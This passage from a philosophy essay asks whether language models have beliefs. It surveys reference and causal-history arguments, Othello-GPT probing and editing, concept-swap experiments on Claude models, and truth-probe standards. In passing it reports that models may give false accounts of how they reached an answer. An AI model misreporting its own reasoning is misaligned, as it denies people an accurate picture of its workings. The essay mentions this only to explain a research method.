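Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer Mandelkern and Linzen. They accept that Lucy can refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him, but think that she must intend to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's point that someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. In their view, Lucy defers to the website because she acquired a concept from it, and that concept explains how she now uses the name. If she later called an aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept. They hold that a model can have neither concept.

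Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection. They reply that the intention must be very slight, since few people could state it, and that it may be only a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see no clear argument that models can't.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to explain reference without intentions, proposing that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of a model's information under that name, then the model refers to the boxer even when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score. This unwelcome result suggests that borrowing a name involves some sensitivity to which of its uses is relevant, as well as a causal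 chain leading back to someone.

Whether models have that sensitivity depends partly on how they behave. If a user says her aardvark is called Napoleon, we can check whether the chatbot goes on to treat Napoleon as an aardvark, for example by suggesting she feed him ants, or starts to mention Waterloo. GPT-4 passed a stricter test when it kept to the name it had invented for Robespierre. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say we merely pretend the chatbot means the aardvark. They compare the chatbot to an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence about a bat. We can't help reading the trail, but we don't think the ant said anything. But the ant won't answer a question about its sentence, so treating it as a speaker doesn't help us predict anything. The chatbot will answer, and we can often predict what it will say.

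### What images and tools change

Goldstein and Levinstein call the octopus argument fragile because it applies only to systems that have nothing but text. Systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini process both pictures and words in a single network. Google's PaLM-E connected a language model to a robot that could find a bag of crisps among other things on a counter and pick it up. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programs, write code, run it, read the error messages and try again.

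When a camera feeds a model a picture of a cat, the causal chain from the cat to the model no longer runs through anyone's opinion about cats. A coding agent has another kind of contact with the world. Its program can crash regardless of what human writers would have expected, and the agent has to take account of the crash to finish its task.

Images also allow something like triangulation. Suppose a cyclist sends a chatbot a photograph of her bicycle and asks why the gears slip. It replies that the cable near the handlebars has frayed. She says that this is the brake cable, and it identifies the gear cable instead. Both have responded to the bicycle and to each other, and she has corrected the chatbot. The exchange falls short of Davidson's picture in that it doesn't alter the model's weights, and unless the system stores a record of it, the next conversation starts afresh. But people forget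 things too, and as Goldstein and Levinstein note, a model can still learn from what it reads within one conversation.

Giving a language model a camera would not change Hattiangadi and Schoubye's minds, since pixels also reach the network as lists of numbers. They disagree with the interpretationist about what goes on inside a believer. Davidson's objection to typed answers, however, is much weaker once an interpreter can see what the model's camera is pointed at.

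### People who learn from books

Davidson's verdict on Swampman does not directly apply to language models. Swampman starts with no causal history, though he has eyes and will soon acquire one. A text-only model has a long history that connects it with houses and rain, but only through people who have beliefs about them. Excluding the model requires a condition that this kind of history fails to meet. The condition must still allow people to have beliefs about distant places and the past, since most people also learn most of what they know about these from others.

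The Norwegian reader who knows California only from books is a useful test case. We can compare her with Swampman on his first morning and with two kinds of model.

| Proposed condition | Swampman | Reader in Norway | Text-only model | Model with images and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some causal chain from the thing believed about | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct contact with that very thing | No | No | No | Sometimes |
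| Direct contact with things of some kind | No | Yes | Only with text | Yes |
| Responding to shared objects together with others | No | Yes | Only to text | In part |

Belief does not require direct contact with what the belief is about. People who have never been to Sacramento can have beliefs about it, and people alive today can have beliefs about Napoleon. A man blind from birth can believe that ripe tomatoes are red, although he learned this entirely from what others say.

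The more promising condition requires direct contact with at least some things in the world. The reader has never seen Sacramento, but she has seen towns and government buildings, and can use that experience to understand what she reads. Everyone who learns from books has had some contact of this kind, even if only through touch, whereas a text-only model has had none. The condition therefore excludes the model but not the reader. Its defender still has to explain why this contact matters so much. If it matters because people without it would reason badly about towns, then it affects behaviour, and we can look for that effect. If the model reasons about towns as well as the reader does, the defender needs another explanation.

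Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a critic who appeals to history must also show that the model lacks the required history. Post-training on human ratings, for example, rewards a model for working out what its readers want. This challenges the claim, made by some, that a model's training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

The condition also won't exclude the systems most people now use. A model that takes in photographs and runs programs has had contact with more than text. A critic could insist on a body or years of childhood, but she would need a reason beyond the fact that humans happen to learn that way.

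### Would the right history answer the worry about imitation?

Suppose a model meets whichever causal-history condition we prefer. Its word "rain" refers to rain, and it has seen rain through a camera. We may still suspect that when it says "It's raining", it is only producing the caption a human would have written for the picture.

A recording of Davidson saying that it is raining has the right causal history. Its words mean that it is raining because he meant that by them, but the recorder doesn't believe that it is raining. History can therefore help settle what an utterance is about without showing that whatever produced it believes it. Swampman, by contrast, fails every history condition in the table, yet he isn't a mimic in the biological sense, because nobody made him to resemble Davidson and no audience shaped him.

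The two issues are in some tension. The octopus's defenders say that a model's words refer to things because the model took them from people who used them to refer to things. But critics point to the same borrowing when they say that the model is copying people. The better the chain through human writers explains a model's ability to talk about California, the more inclined these critics will be to say that the beliefs belong to the writers.

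A model's contact with the world counts against the imitation explanation when it doesn't pass through human writers, and an interpretationist can accept the reason for this without making causal history a condition on belief. If an agent changes its program because a test failed, and keeps changing it until the test passes, the failed test explains its behaviour better than any fact about what people usually write, because the behaviour depends more on how things are than on what anyone has said about them. An interpreter should want to know about a model's past because it helps her judge which explanation is better, even if she thinks Swampman had beliefs the moment the lightning struck.

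## Does belief require the right internal structure, and do language models have it?

A recording of Davidson saying that it is raining has a suitable history but no beliefs. One natural explanation is that nothing inside the recorder does what a belief about rain does in a person. Philosophers who find this convincing put a structural condition on belief, but they disagree about how demanding it should be. Three versions matter for language models, and each is stronger than the one before:

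1. The no-table condition: the system does not produce its behaviour by looking up each response in a stored list.
2. The representation condition: some internal state carries the content of the belief, such as that it is raining, and helps to cause the behaviour that the belief is supposed to explain.
3. The belief-role condition: that state works as a belief does across different subjects and situations.

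Language models are much easier to look inside than people. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers can read every number in the network, change any of them, and run the same prompt again without the first run affecting the second.

Some of the usual methods for finding out what a person believes don't work on models. Economists, for example, pay people for accurate forecasts. Suppose a forecaster who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her real credence is p, her expected payment changes with x at the rate 2(p − x), so it is highest when she announces p. A model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it.

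### Memorised sums and calculated sums

An interpretationist can deny that Blockhead has beliefs by adopting the no-table condition, a weak requirement that a system's behavior not come from a lookup table. She barely has to change her view to do so, because humans meet the condition however messy their brains turn out to be, and most aliens would too.

Large language models also meet this condition, because they are far too small to store a reply for every conversation. But we can't tell from their size how they do produce replies, and researchers have learned more about this from small networks trained on simple tasks.

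In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got nearly all of its training sums right but got the sums it hadn't trained on wrong, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and much later it began to get the others right too.

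By then the network was using a general method. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that a becomes wa, where w is 2π/113 times some whole number. It can then combine two numbers with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network uses this and the matching rule for sines to give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, but with a single value of w the highest-scoring wrong answers get 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of w. The wrong answers that score highly differ from one value to the next, so the right answer has a clearly higher total.

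The change was more gradual than it looked from outside. Nanda and colleagues found that the network was already developing this method while its answers to the withheld sums were still poor. The memorised answers then faded, probably because training also penalised large weights and the general method could work with smaller ones.

Anyone who tested the network only on its training sums would have found no difference between the memoriser and the calculator. An interpreter who also tested it on the withheld sums could have told them apart by their behaviour. She would have had to look inside the network to learn how the calculator worked, but it isn't obvious that an interpretationist should care about that. Zhong and colleagues later found that networks of a slightly different design could learn to do the same sums by a different method, which uses the average of the two positions on the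 circle. Both kinds of network can add, and it would be odd to credit only one of them with knowing the answers.

### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence for the representation condition comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times during a game, so a player has to know the current colours of the discs to know which moves are legal.

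Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data included neither the board nor the rules, and the network was trained only to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

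To check that the network had not memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened on C5. C5 is one of four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The new network still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time. Some of the test positions had probably come up in training, because games with different openings can reach the same position. But the network was given only lists of moves, and the test lists were not in its training data.

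Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network with probes. A probe is a small separate program that learns to work out some fact from a network's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a particular text. In this case the probe had to say whether a given square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The lowest error rates they found in any layer of each network were these:

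| Network | Linear probe (error, %) | Nonlinear probe (error, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on expert championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

A linear probe can only add up the activations with different weightings, while a nonlinear probe can do more complicated calculations.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Probes on the untrained network do much better than the constant guess, even though that network has learned nothing about Othello. Its activations are a scrambled version of the moves so far, and those moves completely determine the board. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore work out the board for itself, just as someone who knows the rules could work it out from a list of moves, even if the list doesn't represent the board. The probe's success would then be evidence more about the probe than about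 the network. But the same kind of probe has an error rate of 25.4 per cent on the untrained network and 1.7 per cent on the trained one, so training must have made the board much easier to recover.

Even if there is information about the board inside the network, the network may not use it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't guide what the tree does. For Goldstein and Levinstein, a representation must both carry information and affect behaviour, and a probe tests only whether the information is there.

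Li and colleagues edited the activations to test whether the represented board affected the network's predictions. For example, they might take a position with a white disc on E6 and adjust the activations until the probe classified that disc as black. The list of moves stayed the same, but the edited board had different legal moves. If the network was using the board, its predictions should change to match the new legal moves.

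They did this for 1,000 positions that can arise in play and counted the errors in the network's top predictions, compared with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions are an especially good test because the network can't have learned what to do in them from any game in its training data. It seems to compute the legal moves from an internal representation of the board.

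### What sort of board is it?

Because the linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a complicated, nonlinear form. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes do well if they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network represents discs relative to the player who moves next, so the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A probe can detect only the concepts researchers think to test, so its failure may mean that they tested the wrong one.

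The result holds for several types of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and say that the models learned very similar features.

Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's internals in 2024, however, found that it tracks the board using many small rules, each for one part of the board. One neuron roughly follows the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the discs on B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. There is no general version of this rule that works elsewhere on the board. The rule also gives the wrong result when some of those discs do not change hands, and later layers have to correct it. Other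 neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a neater method, but their best guess was that it relies on many local rules like these.

This is still very different from a lookup table, since each rule applies to an enormous number of games. It also results partly from the networks' design. A person can update her picture of the board after every move, but a network of this type can't feed its finished picture from one move back into the early layers that process the next.

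But a patchwork can have gaps, which seem to be worse in networks trained on expert games. According to Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, Vafa and colleagues found that such a network may predict a move after one sequence of moves but reject it after another that leads to the same board. If researchers replace even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it makes illegal moves in most games. An interpreter who credited this network with beliefs about the board would have trouble saying what it believed about a position it treats in two ways.

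Cao and colleagues also show that probes on the network trained on random games can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and can distinguish three kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square. They leave to future work whether editing the activations would produce each kind of illegal move. We therefore know that legality can be read from the network's activations, but not yet whether the network uses the information these probes detect.

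### What the representation condition costs

An interpretationist might be willing to require something like Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. A single internal state that affects many predictions could connect a believer's thoughts and actions, and Blockhead seemed mindless because it had no such state. But requiring a separate state for every belief would exclude too much. You surely believed that elephants are bigger than teaspoons before you read this sentence, but you probably never stored that belief. You would have worked it out from your other beliefs if anyone had asked.

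In an example from Dennett, the designer of a chess program said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This was a true and useful description of its play, but no part of the program contained such a rule. The tendency came from how many other parts worked together. Someone who accepts the strict condition has to say that the program had no such belief, although attributing it would have helped an opponent win.

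The interpretationist would face the same problem with aliens. Suppose we could understand their language and predict their actions from their apparent beliefs, but their scientists could find no part of an alien that carried any particular belief. It would be strange to conclude that they had no beliefs. She should therefore require only that some internal states carry information about the world and combine to produce sensible behaviour on many occasions. This weaker condition excludes Blockhead and the Body, but not Dennett's chess computer or most aliens.

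### Unspoken concepts in production models

Othello-GPT is a small network with one narrow task. The language models that companies sell are vastly larger, and the world they write about is not an eight-by-eight grid. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and looked for concepts that the models use without writing them down. (They couldn't simply ask, since models may give a false account of how they did a sum.)

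Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations partway through the model would affect what it goes on to write. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last layer, from which the model computes the probability of each token. They average over a thousand prompts and over the current and later positions in the text. For every token in the vocabulary this gives a direction in the activations, which is the change that would, on average, do most to make the model write that token sooner or later. They can then see which words a given set of activations favours, even if the model never writes them.

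One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, changing nothing else, the model answered "6".

They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unspoken step, choosing the replacement concept at random. The swap led to the answer that fitted the new concept in 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken concept worked best at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, with a gap of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs, instead of the direction for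 "ant" just having some "6" mixed in.

A single concept can also serve several purposes. In prompts about France, the researchers replaced the concept "France" with "China" inside the model, in the same way each time, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They tried sixteen such questions, about countries, months, animals and numbers. The model ranked the right answer for the new concept first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap often failed, and it worked poorly for numbers. But when it worked, one change inside the model altered its answers to several different questions, as one change in Aunt Bertha alters what she says about her nephew.

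Another of their experiments shows clearly that a model need not use what researchers can read in it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a particular language and four kinds of task. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was readable whichever task the model had. They then swapped it for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
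| Continue the passage | Writes Spanish | Still writes Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. The model clearly uses other information about the language to write Spanish, and the readable concept has almost no effect on that writing. A researcher who had only watched the model continue the passage might have found "Spanish" inside it and wrongly concluded that this concept made it write in Spanish.

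The experiments support the representation condition for production models, at least for some concepts in some tasks, but they don't yet show that the models have beliefs. "Spider" is a concept, while a belief about spiders is a belief that something is true of them, so to find a belief we need to find something that marks a claim as true. After the swap, the model answers a question about ants, and nothing suggests that it has changed its mind about how many legs spiders have. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange", but that didn't mean the model believed anything about oranges.

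### Four standards for belief

The belief-role condition is harder to specify, because it requires an account of what beliefs do. Herrmann and Levinstein offer one for language models. They look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to generate text. They propose four standards that such a state can meet to varying degrees.

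Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, because those beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success. If the state were no better than chance, something else would have to explain the model's many correct answers. Like Davidson's interpreter, who starts with sentences about rain rather than theology, researchers have to start with plain facts. They can't test the state on "humans have free will", because they don't know whether it is true.

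Plain facts are usually also widely believed and easy to look up, so a probe that picks them out may not be detecting truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their data included no negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, the probes turned out not to detect truth in general. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes were trained on some other negated sentences.

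Coherence requires the marks to fit together. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as very likely, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as very unlikely, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same mark. The marks should also be coherent across combinations of sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be odd or even, so the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. But a state can be coherent without representing the model's beliefs. The claims that hold in an imaginary world are perfectly consistent, and the things that most Westerners believe are roughly consistent. Burns and colleagues used coherence to search for a model's beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that the results were fragile for this reason.

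Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way whatever the subject, so that a method for detecting truth in statements about cities also works for statements about plants. Researchers could then use the method to find out what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves. The evidence that models meet this requirement is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false could differ between positive and negative sentences about the same cities. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that later work by Bürger and colleagues finds two directions. One tracks truth in general and extends to new topics, while the other depends on whether the sentence is positive or negative.

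A little algebra shows how this could explain the failure with negated sentences. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose a probe gives weight g to the general direction and weight h to the other, so that its reading is

gt + hst

For positive sentences this is (g + h)t, so the probe separates true from false very well. For negated sentences it is (g − h)t. If g and h are equal, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance, and if h is larger, it does worse than chance. Training on positive sentences alone does not favor either direction over the other.

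Use requires the model to rely on the state as a believer relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella because it is raining. If researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should give worse advice, perhaps recommending a newspaper instead. Marks and Tegmark did a simpler test, in which they altered the internal states thought to mark truth and checked whether the model then misjudged sentences such as "Paris is in France". Use is harder to test in general, because what a believer does also depends on what she wants. For example, an adviser can use true beliefs to give better advice or to lie more convincingly, depending on her aims. Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein still find the evidence on use unclear.

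### Should an interpretationist accept the standards?

Three of the four standards, accuracy, coherence and use, should be familiar to an interpretationist. Accuracy and coherence are the two parts of charity, applied to something inside the model instead of to its speech, and Herrmann and Levinstein draw this comparison too. Use resembles Lewis's requirement that Karl's beliefs help give him good reasons for what he does. An interpretationist can accept all three as descriptions of belief, but she should resist the further claim that a single internal state has to satisfy them, because she has always applied them to the whole person.

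The uniformity requirement is harder for her to defend. Many people can type their PIN on a keypad but can't say it aloud. They know the number in some sense, though their brains are hardly marking one sentence as true for every purpose. If neuroscientists discovered that human brains store facts about places and facts about people in quite different ways, nobody would conclude that humans lack beliefs about one or the other. An alien species might keep a separate system for every subject and still behave as sensibly as we do.

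Herrmann and Levinstein accept much of this. They say that many accounts of belief need no internal representation, that requiring uniformity goes against the spirit of those accounts, and that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. They include uniformity because it makes a model's states useful to us. They also expect models to do better on it as our methods improve, since a better probe may find a uniform pattern where a simple one finds disorder. These reasons make sense for a research programme, but a system can't acquire beliefs because someone has built a better probe. An interpretationist can therefore use uniformity to help find beliefs without making it part of what a belief is.

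### Why internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers could identify a state as a belief by these methods. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent. She argues from it, draws consequences from it and avoids contradicting it, whatever she privately thinks. A language model could do something similar. If a user writes "assume the meeting is on Tuesday", the model will plan the week on that basis, and some internal state presumably helps it do so.

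A model could accept a claim on any subject without believing it, and that acceptance could be accurate, useful and coherent with the other things it accepts. A probe would have difficulty telling this state from belief. According to Friedman and Duede, we tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while what someone accepts depends on what she is trying to do and what is at stake. A barrister who argues her client's case in court may still bet her own money against him. To find out which state a model is in, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how it responds.

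They support this with a case from neuroscience. Some fish navigate in the dark using a weak electric field, and when two of them meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists had studied this response by applying signals to a fish's whole body. Others then watched the fish hunting and realised that prey affect only a small part of the field. Localised signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed. The scientists had to know what the fish were doing before they could tell what to look for in the brain.

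This seems right, and interpretationists, who define belief by what it explains, should welcome it. The Othello experiments also depend on behaviour. We call what the probe reads a board because we know the rules of the game, and we think the network uses it because editing it changes the predicted moves. But the objection applies more to narrow tests than to looking inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues learned that "Spanish" plays a limited role by following it through four tasks, and neither the lens nor the model's answers alone would have shown this. Researchers could likewise follow a candidate for belief through conversations with different evidence and stakes. Friedman and Duede allow for such work, since they want internal methods to play a smaller part in a wider study of behaviour.

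### Could a good imitator meet the conditions?

On present evidence, language models meet the no-table condition, and some meet the representation condition for particular concepts and tasks. No one has yet shown that a model meets the belief-role condition. Researchers have found promising signs of a general mark for truth, but they have tested it on fairly simple sentences and know much less about how models use it.

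A model that met all three conditions might still be an imitator. Othello-GPT was trained only to continue games as its random players would, and it came to represent the board because that helped it predict their moves. The representation is part of how it imitates, so finding one can't show that a system isn't imitating. But such a representation does count against a cruder claim that critics sometimes make, that an imitator has learned only which words tend to follow which and nothing about what the words describe.

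The belief-role condition comes closer to separating belief from imitation, but the usual tests for it can miss one kind of imitation. A state that tracks what well-informed writers believe would help a model predict human writing. On settled questions, this state would be accurate and coherent, it could work the same way for every subject, and the model would use it all the time. Herrmann and Levinstein list what most Westerners believe among the things a probe might find by mistake. To distinguish such a state from one that tracks the truth, researchers need questions that well-informed writers get wrong.

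Answering those questions would not fully settle the matter, because writers also disagree with one another. A model has to keep track of what astronomers think about the shape of the earth and what flat-earthers think, and it may use much the same internal mechanisms for both.

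## Whose beliefs does a model's text express?

Davidson's interpreter could assume that everything Kurt said came from one man with one set of beliefs. A language model has learned from millions of writers who disagree with one another, and it can continue a page by any of them. An interpreter therefore has to decide what the believer would be before she can say what the model's text shows about belief.

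### One model, two opinions

Suppose someone gives a pretrained model the opening of a university lecture, "We know that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* because". The model writes that his name appears on early editions, and that two actors who had worked with him published his collected plays in 1623. In a new conversation, the same person gives it the opening of an article from the newsletter of a society that credits the plays to the Earl of Oxford: "The man from Stratford cannot have written *Hamlet* because". This time the model writes that the man's will mentions no books, and that only someone with the Earl's education could have written the plays.

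In each conversation she points out that the Earl died in 1604, before several of the plays appeared. The lecturer agrees that this rules him out, while the newsletter's author replies that friends brought out the plays he had left behind. Each answer fits the speaker's other beliefs, so a charitable reader of either conversation would attribute a coherent set of beliefs to its speaker. But the same model wrote both speakers' answers, and the two sets of beliefs contradict each other.

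Pretraining makes this likely. A perfect imitator of human writers would continue a text with the probabilities

P(next words | text so far) = Σ_k P(kind k | text so far) × P(next words | kind k, text so far)

where k runs over the different kinds of writer. Suppose that 2 per cent of people who write about this question favour the Earl, that 30 per cent of them say "the man from Stratford" in their first sentence, and that 0.2 per cent of other writers do. (These figures are invented.) Once the phrase appears, the probability that the writer favours the Earl rises from 2 per cent to 75 per cent. An independent second clue, twenty times as common among his supporters, raises it to 98 per cent. A model need not do this sum explicitly, but it has to match the result to get the lowest loss. A few early clues can therefore decide which view it takes.

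The interpreter gains nothing by attributing both views to the model, since she would still need the prompt to predict which one it will express. But the conflict doesn't prove that there is no believer. A school debater may argue for a motion on Monday and against it on Tuesday, and we explain both speeches by one set of beliefs and a wish to win.

### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) treats the speaker in a model's text as a character the model plays. The paper mainly discusses pretrained models that developers turn into chatbots with a hidden prompt, which describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The model then continues the dialogue as someone fitting that description would. On the authors' view, the model has no beliefs of its own, so the lecturer and the newsletter's author are two characters it plays.

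A model also makes some mistakes because it is playing a knowledgeable person from an earlier date. Suppose a model finished its training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it tells a user that France are the champions. A knowledgeable person would have said so in 2018 but wouldn't today.

Shanahan and colleagues think a model is more like an improviser than an actor who knows her part before she goes on stage. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. When she gives up, the chatbot names an object, such as a piano. If she then has it generate that last answer again from exactly the same conversation, it sometimes names a different object, such as a wardrobe, which also fits all its earlier answers. If it had chosen a piano at the start, it would name a piano every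 time. Instead, each answer has only narrowed the range of objects it can name without contradicting itself. Shanahan and colleagues think a model similarly keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, which they call a superposition.

The game shows how a charitable reading can go wrong. Someone who read only the transcript would conclude that the chatbot had a piano in mind, and nothing in the transcript would contradict her. An interpretationist can accept this correction, because she also counts what a system would have said as part of its behaviour. But the game doesn't show that a model is uncommitted about everything. If the user regenerates the answer to "What is the capital of France?", she should keep getting "Paris". Shanahan and colleagues also note that a chatbot could avoid the problem in the game by recording an object in hidden notes.

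Models can also settle some of what they write in advance. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found that the concept "rabbit" was active inside the model before it began the line.

It is harder to say whether a character can really believe anything. Hamlet believes that his uncle is a murderer, but nobody thinks Hamlet is a real believer. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) discusses two people, Roberta and Callum, playing a role-playing game. We can predict their characters efficiently only by considering what the characters believe and want, so by interpretationist standards the characters are at least plausible candidates for having minds. An interpretationist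 can resist this conclusion because the players already have minds, and we need the players' beliefs to predict some of what the characters do. For example, Callum's character may leave the tavern early because Callum believes he has a train to catch.

Shanahan and colleagues can't reply that the player's beliefs explain a chatbot's text better than the character's do, because they think that whatever plays the character has no beliefs. They say that the character only appears to have beliefs, but an interpretationist who accepts the rest of their view has reason to say that it does have them, provided that it lasts long enough and is consistent enough to be worth interpreting.

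### One believer per conversation

Characters can be hard to tell apart. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the believer to the record of a single conversation, which is easier to trace. He sets aside the dispute about whether this believer really believes anything by introducing the term quasi-belief. On the definition that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as believing that p. This condition is easy to meet, and even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat. Chalmers uses the condition only to define his term, but interpretationists place the same condition on belief itself. For them, quasi-beliefs are beliefs, so they can use his account of who has them.

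Beckmann and Butlin explain why Chalmers rejects the more obvious candidates for the believer. He rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one context to another. He rejects the hardware because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a chatbot to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts over time although no single computer holds it. Chalmers identifies the believer with what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps that each take over the record of the conversation from the step before. A thread can continue even if the model is changed halfway through.

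The lecture and the newsletter belong to different threads, so neither believer contradicts itself. But the same conflict can arise within one thread. Congdon objects that a model's quasi-beliefs invert as soon as a user tells it to act as a villain, and concludes that anything so easily displaced is a prediction from context and not a psychological state. That conclusion seems too hasty when the user has openly asked for a performance and the model returns to its earlier views once she tells it to stop, though the objection is stronger if the model doesn't return to them.

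Beckmann and Butlin report a different objection from Birch, who thinks the lasting partner in a conversation is an illusion because little more than the transcript connects one step with the next. They reply that a model also draws on stored results of its earlier calculations. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction that follows 100 earlier tokens uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to them, each carrying 128 numbers. The rhyme shows that these links can carry a plan. Beckmann and Butlin would therefore count two believers where one model replaces another, since the new model would have only the transcript and might finish the line with "habit".

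An interpretationist should also worry about treating each thread as a separate subject, because dividing a subject into smaller ones always makes coherence easier to find. If every sentence had its own believer, no believer would ever contradict itself, but attributing beliefs would not help anyone predict anything. When an interpreter opens a new conversation, she expects the model to know the capital of France before it has written a word, because of what it wrote in other conversations. Chalmers can say that all of a model's threads start with the same quasi-beliefs, but then much of the interpreter's success in predicting a thread comes from what it shares with the others.

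### Make-believe

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, partly because no one intends to communicate anything with them, but that we treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. On this view, we don't need to find someone who believes what the text says. The philosopher Kendall Walton calls the objects in such games props. A prop's real features determine what the players should imagine, whatever its maker intended. An actor can use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, and cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story can make us laugh.

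Mallory applies this to Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA. Weizenbaum called such reactions delusional thinking. But she had watched him work on the program for months, and Mallory thinks she was imagining a therapist, not believing that ELIZA was one. Mallory accepts that some chatbot users are deluded.

We can also learn about the world from make-believe. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you learn where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. Mallory thinks we can learn the capital of Burkina Faso from a digital assistant in a similar way.

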